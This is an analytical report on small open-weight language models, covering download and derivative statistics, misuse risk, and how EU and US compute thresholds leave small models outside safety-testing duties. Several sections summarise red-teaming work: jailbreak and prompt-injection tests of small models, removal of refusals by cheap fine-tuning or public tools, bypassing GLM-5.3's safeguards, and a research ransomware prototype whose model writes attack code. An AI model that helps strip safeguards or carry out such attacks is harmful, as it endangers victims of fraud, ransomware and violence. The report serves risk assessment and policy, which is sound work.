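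### The most popular text-writing models

Lambert and Brand's count is better suited to this question because it leaves out embedding models and image generators. It covers the prominent language models released since ChatGPT, including some that also accept images. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had 33.8% of the downloads, more than any other size band. All the smaller models together had about 41%.

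Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models in each band, as of 23 May 2026. They assign mixture-of-experts models to bands by total parameters.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Its downloads | Top ten combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 million | 299 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 207 million | 844 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 152 million | 650 million |
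| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million | 276 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 22 million | 87 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million | 78 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million | 119 million |

Of the downloads in the last column, 76% went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 8% to models with more than 100 billion. Models above 250 billion parameters had more downloads than either of the two size bands below them, so popularity doesn't fall steadily with size.

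The ten most downloaded models on the whole list range from 0.6 to about 20 billion parameters, so the largest is a little over 30 times the size of the smallest. Özcan and colleagues found a factor of about 400 in data from July 2025, when half of the top ten were general-purpose models less than a year old. Lambert and Brand's figures are running totals, which favour models that have been available for longer, and this may explain part of the difference. In both cases, the most popular open models differ too much to share one level of risk.

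Small models also lead partly because developers publish so many of them. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026) corrects for this by comparing only the leading models at each size. A typical leading model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as one with more than 100 billion. Total downloads for May show a wider gap of 5 to 13 times, depending on which size bands are compared.

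### What counts as a download

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A programmer who starts the same program 50 times on fresh rented machines may generate 50 downloads. Software companies also test their products automatically, often many times a day, and each test may fetch a model. They usually choose a tiny one because it loads quickly. Tutorials also add downloads, since most people who follow one will download the model it names.

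Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this noise in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. They used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, counted each user at most once a day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. This left 2.2 billion downloads, while the site's public counters had reached 45.4 billion by October 2025. The two totals aren't calculated in quite the same way, but the difference suggests that about 95% of recorded downloads were repeats.

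Even after cleaning, Longpre and colleagues' data included many downloads that did not reflect actual use. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloaded OPT-125M, an old 125-million-parameter model, as part of its own testing. The researchers therefore based some rankings only on downloads from a model's first year. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, was the most downloaded, with 2.8% of the total. Compressed versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B had about 1% each.

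Large models therefore do better once repeats and old models are removed, but small ones still account for most downloads. The median downloaded model of any kind had 406 million parameters in 2025, up from 326 million in 2023. The mean rose much faster, from 827 million to 20.8 billion, because of a few enormous models rather than a general switch to large ones.

Other errors make the counts too low. A company can download a model from Hugging Face once and copy it to a thousand machines. Alibaba also distributes its Qwen models through its own site, ModelScope. Many people who run models on laptops use converted copies that volunteers publish under other names. One publisher of such copies, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Lambert and Brand track the developers' original releases, so they probably miss much of the local use of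 small models.

### Companies' own figures

In April 2026, Google reported its own counts of over 400 million Gemma downloads and more than 100,000 variants. Its announcement doesn't break these down by model size, define "variant", or separate people from automated systems.

In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads since the start of the year, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Downloads from other sites could account for some of the gap. Qwen led by a wide margin on either figure, since Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta.

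### Which models do the most work?

A model that is downloaded often may be used very little. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that one downloaded copy may never run while another answers billions of requests. He suggests that ranking models by the computation they perform could give a very different order from ranking them by downloads.

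The best-known public data on this come from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to models hosted by many providers. It publishes rankings by tokens processed, and it gave Lambert and Brand past figures for the ten leading open models in each month. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 processed up to 75.6% of these tokens in June 2025. In January 2026, two developers of very large models accounted for more than half of the total. DeepSeek still had 31.1%, and Xiaomi had 27.2%, thanks to a 309-billion-parameter model released the month before.

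Meta's Llama models, by contrast, had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Qwen, but their share of OpenRouter's tokens had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025. Lambert and Brand argue that downloads and other measures of use follow the same trends. That seems right for the rise of Chinese developers, but the measures clearly give different results for model size.

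OpenRouter's figures have their own bias towards large models. Someone who can run a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop has little reason to pay for a hosted one, and the figures don't count local use. They also cover only ten models a month, which leaves out small models that each have a modest number of users. Longpre and colleagues decided not to rely on OpenRouter because it has a limited choice of models and a limited customer base, and because it attracts extra traffic for models that have no API elsewhere.

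Download counts and token counts describe different people. Download counts are better evidence of how many places a model has reached, while token counts are better evidence of how much it is used through hosted services. Neither measures how much text people generate at home, which is the use that developers of open models are least able to supervise.

### Which models do people adapt?

People who publish a fine-tuned model on Hugging Face can tag it with the model they started from. Lambert and Brand used these tags to count derivatives, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%.

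Hugging Face's count for summer 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total is 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at around 58,000. As with downloads, the totals depend heavily on what is counted. In March, Hugging Face had put Qwen's total at over 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name. In August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000.

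These counts don't directly show which sizes people adapt most, because they group derivatives by developer, and Qwen's models alone range from 0.5 to 397 billion parameters. Indirect evidence suggests that people adapt small models most. Qwen leads among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with 44% of downloads, and it also dominates derivatives. DeepSeek leads above 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads, but Lambert and Brand describe heavy use of a few flagship models rather than a broad range of derivatives. In December 2023, when Mistral AI briefly had 57% of new derivatives, its main models were Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B.

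Small models are probably popular because they cost less. AI World (2025) links the rapid growth in new models since 2024 to small fine-tuned ones, which more people can afford to make. Alibaba's Qwen models attract people partly because of their size, but also because Alibaba releases new versions often and mostly allows commercial use.

### What this means for release decisions

When a developer releases a family of models, the small ones are likely to be downloaded most. In Lambert and Brand's lists, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 have about 163 million downloads. Meta cleared these small models using test results from the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which have about 46 million downloads. Likewise, gpt-oss-20b has almost twice as many downloads as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI tested more thoroughly.

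This matters most for ordinary faults, such as the unsafe sexual answers about minors that the 20b gave four times as often as the 120b. If use were proportional to downloads and people asked both models the same questions, the 20b would give about seven times as many of these answers in total. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

Wide use also multiplies benefits. A small improvement in how a 1-billion-parameter model handles medical questions or a neglected language could help more people than a large improvement in a model that few can run.

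Faults in popular small models also last a long time. In May 2026, two later releases of Mistral 7B Instruct still ranked among the ten most downloaded models of their size, as did a version of Llama 2 from 2023. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), Hugging Face held 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of them. If the team fixed a fault in an original model, outsiders would have to redo thousands of conversions before many laptop users got the fix.

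A high download count alone doesn't show that a model does harm. The count doesn't separate downloads by fraudsters from those by students or automated tests, and most of the 108 million downloads of Qwen3-0.6B could come from automated tests of other software. An unpopular model can still be dangerous, because a group trying to make a biological weapon needs only one copy and can download an obscure model as easily as a popular one.

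## Can small size make misuse easier?

Small size can make some kinds of misuse easier, because more people can run a small model, and can do so without any company noticing. A scammer may get all the help they need from a model on a cheap laptop. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network needs a much stronger model, and can often rent one. Small open models therefore probably add most to common harms that take little skill, such as fraud, and least to rare harms that take a lot of skill. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, because nobody can observe what people do with models on their own computers.

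### What small size changes

Running a very large open model usually means renting chips from a cloud company, which has the customer's account and payment details. The company can close the account, and a court can order it to hand over records. Someone running a small model on a laptop doesn't need a cloud company, which is why the NTIA considered a model's size important to whether takedown requests work.

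Companies that monitor how people use their models do catch misuse. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and said it had banned and reported accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A cloud company that only rents out chips would learn much less, since it doesn't normally read what its customers write. Running a large open model on rented chips therefore leaves more of a record than running a small one on a laptop, but involves far less supervision than using a model through a company's API.

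Small models are also cheaper to run and change. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safeguards once took a senior data scientist but now takes only an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). By comparison, the chips needed to load Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $300,000. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about one-fiftieth as much computation per token as a 405-billion-parameter one, although small models often write more tokens to finish a task. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the same text would also cost about one-fiftieth as much.

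Small models are also easy to share. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told the NTIA that controlling the spread of smaller models would be "much harder if not impossible". It was arguing that the government should judge large open models by the risk they add. If small models carry similar risks and nobody can contain them, restricting large ones achieves less.

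### When wider access outweighs lower capability

A simple formula helps to compare the two effects:

expected harm = number of misusers × chance each succeeds × harm per success

In the invented examples below, ten times as many people misuse the small model as the large one.

| Misuse and model | Misusers | Chance each succeeds | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, large model | 1,000 | 20% | $5,000 | $1 million |
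| Fraud, small model | 10,000 | 10% | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Attack on a power grid, large model | 20 | 5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Attack on a power grid, small model | 200 | 0.1% | $100 million | $20 million |

The small model halves a fraudster's chance of success, but ten times as many people try, so the expected harm is five times higher. For the power grid, the chance of success is 50 times lower, so the expected harm falls to a fifth. If a success does the same damage with either model, the small one leads to more harm when

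nₛ / nₗ > pₗ / pₛ

Here n is the number of misusers, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and s and l stand for the small and large models.

Even when a small model does less harm than a large one, the harm may still be unacceptable. If each of 200 attempts has a 0.1% chance of success, there is about an 18% chance of at least one successful attack on the grid. The large model's chance is much higher, at 64%, but that would be a poor reason to accept the small model's risk.

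The table also leaves out what people could do without either model. Suppose fraudsters already succeed 9% of the time. The small model then adds only one percentage point to each fraudster's chance of success, or $500,000 of harm. The large model adds 11 points for a tenth as many people, or $550,000, so it is now slightly worse. A developer that counts every fraud committed with a small model will therefore overestimate the harm the model adds, especially for crimes that are already easy to commit.

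A tenfold difference in reach may also be an overestimate, since leading small models typically have only about four times as many downloads as leading models above 100 billion parameters. If misusers followed the same pattern, a small model would have to be more than a quarter as useful as a large one to cause more harm, but nobody knows whether they do. People who can run only a small model may also have less money and skill than those who could run a large one, which would further lower their chance of success.

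### Ransomware written by a 20-billion-parameter model

Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) reported finding the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET found the samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking, and had not seen anyone use them in an attack.

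Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. So PromptLock is evidence of what a model can do, but not a case of criminal misuse.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains instructions in plain English instead of finished attack code. During the attack, the program sends these instructions one at a time to a language model, which writes the code. The model surveys the computer, picks out sensitive files, steals, encrypts or destroys them, and writes a ransom note. The researchers tested the program with both gpt-oss models on three mock targets: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. They planted ten sensitive files among hundreds of ordinary ones and ran each model ten times on each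 target.

| Result | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which the model extracted the files' contents | 28 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Chosen files on which the attack worked | 90% | 96% |
| Correct encryption code | 1 of 8 runs | Every run |

The 20b was worse than the 120b at everything except extracting the contents of files, which the 120b often refused to do as harmful. A criminal who used the models as OpenAI released them might therefore have found the 20b more convenient. But a criminal could also remove the 120b's refusals, and would then probably prefer it for every step.

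The 20b and the 120b differ most in encryption. The 20b's mistakes were mostly small, and Raz and colleagues think an attacker could usually work around them, but they conclude that encryption needs a larger model. OpenAI reported testing only the 120b for cyberattacks, and the 120b was indeed more capable at this step.

Raz and colleagues chose open models partly because cloud providers block such requests and suspend the accounts behind them. Avoiding suspension matters much more to a criminal than saving on computation. A complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would have cost $0.70 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-5. They cite average ransom payments above $2 million in 2025, so saving $0.70 per attack would hardly matter. They expect the larger saving to come from replacing skilled staff, which would make it profitable to attack people and firms that are now too small to target.

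The prototype also skips much of what makes a real attack difficult. It starts on a computer that the attacker has already infected, and it doesn't spread to other machines or try to evade security software. Criminals can already rent finished ransomware from groups such as LockBit. A small model would add little to most criminals' chance of success until it could also help them break in.

Criminals could in principle pack a small model inside their software, so that the attack runs without contacting a server. PromptLock did not do this. ESET told The Hacker News (2025) that the whole model could be several gigabytes, and that an attacker could instead connect the victim's network to a server running gpt-oss-20b. Defenders could detect or block that connection, and Raz and colleagues recommend that organisations control which AI services their computers can contact. They also warn that malicious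 software could look for a language model already installed on the victim's computer.

A compressed 2-billion-parameter model takes up about 1 GB, which is small enough to hide in a large application. But if a model with ten times as many parameters usually made mistakes in its encryption code, one that small would probably make even more. An attacker has to choose between a model that is easy to hide and one that can write working encryption code. That could change as small models get better at programming.

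### A small model trained to persuade

How a developer trains a model seems to affect its political persuasiveness at least as much as its size does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

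Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with roughly a fiftieth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o, so we would expect it to be about 2.7 points less persuasive than GPT-4o on this trend.

The researchers then closed a gap of about that size without making the model larger. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model that predicts how much each reply will change someone's mind. At every turn, Llama 3.1 8B wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o still did better, at nearly 12 points.

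Writing 12 replies with an 8-billion-parameter model takes less than a quarter of the computation needed to write one reply with a 405-billion-parameter model. Someone spreading propaganda could get that much computing power.

The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about small models, because the model that picked the replies was a version of GPT-4o. The system therefore depended on a large model that OpenAI could have withdrawn. A propagandist who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to train an open model to pick the replies, using thousands of conversations with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test how well that would work. Simply fine-tuning Llama on successful conversations would have been easier, but it produced no significant improvement.

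Persuading paid survey participants is also easier than getting strangers to talk politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. If people do talk to it, some of the effect can last; between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate, but this would not deter a propagandist.

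A small model can be almost as likely as a large one to succeed at persuasion, so wider access to it is likely to matter more than the difference in success. For example, readers could hardly tell real reviews from fake ones that people wrote with the smallest GPT-2.

### Do small models refuse less often?

Raz and colleagues' 20b model refused less often than the 120b, and OpenAI's own tests also found it less safe in most categories. A test of even smaller models seems at first to show a very clear effect of size. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, gave ten open models 94 prompts designed to make them break their rules. Four of the model families came in two sizes:

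| Family | Smaller variant | Unsafe answers | Larger variant | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 1.7 billion | 71% | 4 billion | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 63% | 4 billion | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5 billion | 34% | 7 billion | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 31% | 3 billion | 0% |

A score of exactly 0% for every larger variant is suspicious. Two other models that scored 0%, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often gave empty replies, which the researchers counted as safe. The researchers think safety training caused the empty replies, but a fault in the test setup could also explain them. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B Instruct had fully answered most dangerous questions.

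The pattern also did not hold in a second test, which used 73 longer prompts. Llama 3.2 3B gave unsafe answers to 36 of the 52 prompts it completed, compared with 7 of 42 for the 1-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 1.7B, the worst model in the first test, gave unsafe answers to only 8 of 55. The larger Qwen model produced no usable answers, so its count of zero unsafe answers is not evidence that it is safe. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't explain safety and that the way developers train models to refuse probably matters more. Another language model did most of the grading, and people checked only some of its decisions.

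Together with the OpenAI results, this is moderate evidence that very small models often have weaker refusals. It is much weaker evidence that small size causes the weakness, since developers may put less safety work into their smallest models. Someone building an app can partly compensate by having a second model check each answer. When Jaiswal and colleagues did this, Llama 3.2 1B gave unsafe answers to about 9.5% of a new set of prompts.

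### Thousands of models without refusals

People can cheaply remove the refusals built into open models of any size, and they often publish the result so that others don't have to. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. CBS News later counted more than 8,000.

The Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to its report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The report also describes an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 that answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code to steal credit card details. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool the newspaper used, claims that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it, which have 13 million downloads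 in total.

These figures show that altered models are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of how many people misuse them. The model counts probably include the same model in several sizes and file formats, but they also miss models altered in other ways. The 13 million figure comes from the tool's author. If about 95% of it were repeats, as seems to be the case across Hugging Face as a whole, around 650,000 would remain. None of the counts separates small models from large ones.

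People also have legitimate reasons to use a model that never refuses. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and the police may want to simulate a terrorist attack. Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Google told the newspaper that such alterations are a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its own models before release to help prevent harmful results.

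The known cases of misuse are anecdotes. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was referred to Weidmann's tool. Several people on X said they had made pornography with altered models. NPR's report doesn't give model sizes for these cases, and the first two show intent but no completed crime.

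The clearest widespread misuse of open models involves images. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), altered open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This supports the view that freely available models without oversight attract misuse that needs little skill. It doesn't show that small language models cause similar harm, because an image can itself be the abuse, while text usually has to persuade or instruct someone to cause harm.

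Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about altered models encouraging people to commit violence than about the information they provide. Some of these models cheerfully encourage users who talk about building a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. Encouragement takes no specialist knowledge, so a small model's limited factual knowledge would not prevent it.

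### Why a serious attacker may ignore small models

An attacker with money and skill has better options than a small model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with trusted defenders because of its hacking ability.

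In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. In a harder test of 100 tasks, Anthropic measured whether the models could take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 managed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that two other open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0%.

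If Kimi K3 can't complete any of these tasks, a model that fits on a laptop almost certainly can't either. Its chance of success at attacks this difficult is close to zero, so even a hundredfold increase in users makes little difference.

GLM-5.3's own safeguards would do little to discourage an attacker. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it benefits from this comparison. Government testers have reached similar conclusions about capability, though. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2, the previous version, was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI, its British counterpart, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven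 months behind the best closed models.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. That is far more than the cost of ten minutes on an ordinary computer, but a ransomware gang could easily afford it, and only one person has to pay it before sharing the altered copy. Running that copy is a more lasting obstacle because it takes an enormous amount of computing power to reach a workable speed, as Tom's Hardware notes.

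An attacker can rent by the hour the computing power needed to run a large model. Renting involves a cloud company, which someone running a small model can avoid, but the company could intervene only if it noticed the attack. A well-funded group could also buy its own machines, since even Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end desktop computers. The need for large hardware therefore excludes hobbyists and petty criminals more reliably than it excludes governments or organised crime.

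Anthropic's tests also suggest that smaller models can do some of what larger ones can. A lighter version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack after 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of its own work, at a cost of $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. "Lighter" here only means smaller than GLM-5.3, and working from published flaws is easier than finding new ones. Still, many computers run software with published flaws that their owners haven't fixed, so a small model that could build such attacks would help even attackers who can't find new flaws.

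Defenders can use open models too. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that open weights could just as easily make it harder to develop safeguards. When the task is analysing a sophisticated attack, the companies' argument applies more to strong models than to small ones. But small models can screen large numbers of messages cheaply, as Mistral's moderation filter does. This could help against scams and abuse, where small models are most likely to be misused.

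People also have time to respond to common harms. If a small model made fraud noticeably easier, banks would see more fraud within months and could tighten their checks, even though nobody could recall the model. A developer could consider the increase in fraud before publishing its next model. A rare attack that causes severe harm may give no such warning, so a developer would have to rely on tests it ran before release.

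## Which legal duties do small open models escape?

As of November 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States routinely requires developers to test small models for dangerous abilities before publishing them. The laws on catastrophic harm cover only models trained with far more compute than a small model usually gets. The EU still requires the developers of most new small models to disclose some information about their training data, and laws against particular uses of AI apply to models of any size.

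These laws mostly count training compute, which we can estimate as six operations per parameter per token. Some also consider a developer's revenue.

| Law | Status | Compute test | Revenue test | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Apply since August 2025 | Over 10²³ FLOP | None | No separate test |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Apply since August 2025 | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | No separate test |
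| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties above $500 million a year | No separate test |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties above $500 million a year | Separate test removed in March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties above $500 million a year | Probably no separate test |

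### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, who are usually the developers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

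Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that an earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. That draft would have covered a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, but the final version doesn't. Many models still exceed the final compute threshold. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 that do and another 126 that might, The Stack reported. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

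A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models can skip only the documentation. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) notes that this exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and share the model freely. Mistral's Ministral 8B probably would not qualify, because its licence is research-only.

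None of these basic duties requires a developer to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon. That duty begins at the second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", as Slaughter and May explain, and its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including safety risks and loss of control. The exemption for open models does not apply above this threshold.

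The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results and number of users. Only this power could impose the law's heavier duties on a small model. However, nobody knows how many people will use a model until it is released. The Commission could order the provider of a popular open model to assess its risks, but the provider couldn't withdraw the copies people already had. The power would do more good if the Commission used it based on test results, before the developer released the model or its next version.

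### An 8-billion-parameter model and the thresholds

Take a model with 8.2 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, the figures usually given for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B:

6 × (8.2 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Threshold | How the model compares | Size that reaches it with 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (EU, basic duties) | 18 times over | 0.46 billion parameters |
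| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU, systemic risk) | 18% of the threshold | 46 billion parameters |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (the three US states) | 1.8% of the threshold | 460 billion parameters |

So only the EU's basic duties apply to the model. More training text would hardly change this, because a developer would have to train the same model on about 200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and about 2,000 trillion to reach 10²⁶. The sizes in the last column are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

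Mixture-of-experts models can be much larger and still stay below the thresholds, because the formula counts only active parameters. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Its initial training would have to use about 40 trillion tokens to reach the EU's upper threshold and about 400 trillion to reach the American one. Compute thresholds can therefore exclude a model that needs two high-end desktop computers to run, as well as one that fits on a laptop.

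Training a 405-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a new model of that kind would have to meet the EU's systemic-risk duties, but small variants like Llama 3.2 1B and 3B would not. In effect, the law requires the developer to test the largest model, as Meta did, but not to explain why the results apply to the smaller ones.

### People who modify a model

Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider with their own duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main criterion is compute. According to Slaughter and May, the change should take more than a third of the original model's training compute to count.

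For the 8.2-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train it on another 12 trillion tokens. Dombrowski and colleagues removed models' safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 examples. If each example ran to 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, several hundred million times less than the guideline. Compute is a reasonable measure of whether someone has made a model much more capable, but not of whether they have removed its refusals.

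The rule protects ordinary users, such as a school that adapts a small model to its curriculum and shouldn't have to meet the same duties as the company that built it. But someone who publishes a version of the model with its refusals removed will also almost never count as a provider based on compute alone.

### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California became the first US state to enact a law requiring safety disclosures from developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

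Anyone who releases such a model must publish a short report on its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments for each new model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

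SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts. Small models escape the law's duties because they take too little compute to train, even when a large company makes them. Google's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a risk assessment for a Gemma model that took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models, but doesn't require it.

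SB 53 does not mention distillation, and it gives no clear reason to add a frontier model's compute to the total for a new small model trained on its outputs. Pruning is harder to classify. A developer who deletes parts of a frontier model and retrains the rest has arguably made a "material modification" to an existing model, and the law counts the original training run in such cases. On that reading, a pruned model could be small enough to run on a laptop and still legally be a frontier model. The developers of two small models with the same abilities could then have different legal duties because one used pruning and the other used distillation.

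The law also has an unusual rule on marginal risk. It excludes harm from information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if that information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger just because another company's open model gives the same answers. This keeps the baseline from rising with every release, but only for models large enough to be covered.

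### The distillation clause that New York dropped

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had two definitions of a frontier model. One covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other covered models distilled from a frontier model, if training the smaller model cost more than $5 million in compute.

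The clause would probably have missed most models that run on a laptop. Suppose that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, using the two figures in the main definition. The clause's $5 million threshold would then buy 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Training an 8.2-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens would cost about $1.8 million, so computing would have to be almost three times as expensive for the clause to apply. A 30-billion-parameter model like Meta's Muse Glimmer would reach the threshold at about 28 trillion tokens.

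The bill also described distillation as a way to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. Meta calls Glimmer generally less capable than Muse Spark, the model it was distilled from, so Meta could have argued that the clause didn't apply even if Glimmer had cost enough to qualify. The duties also fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have been exempt.

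Still, the bill would have barred a covered developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of misuse or autonomous behaviour. The developer of an open model would have had to judge that risk before publishing the model.

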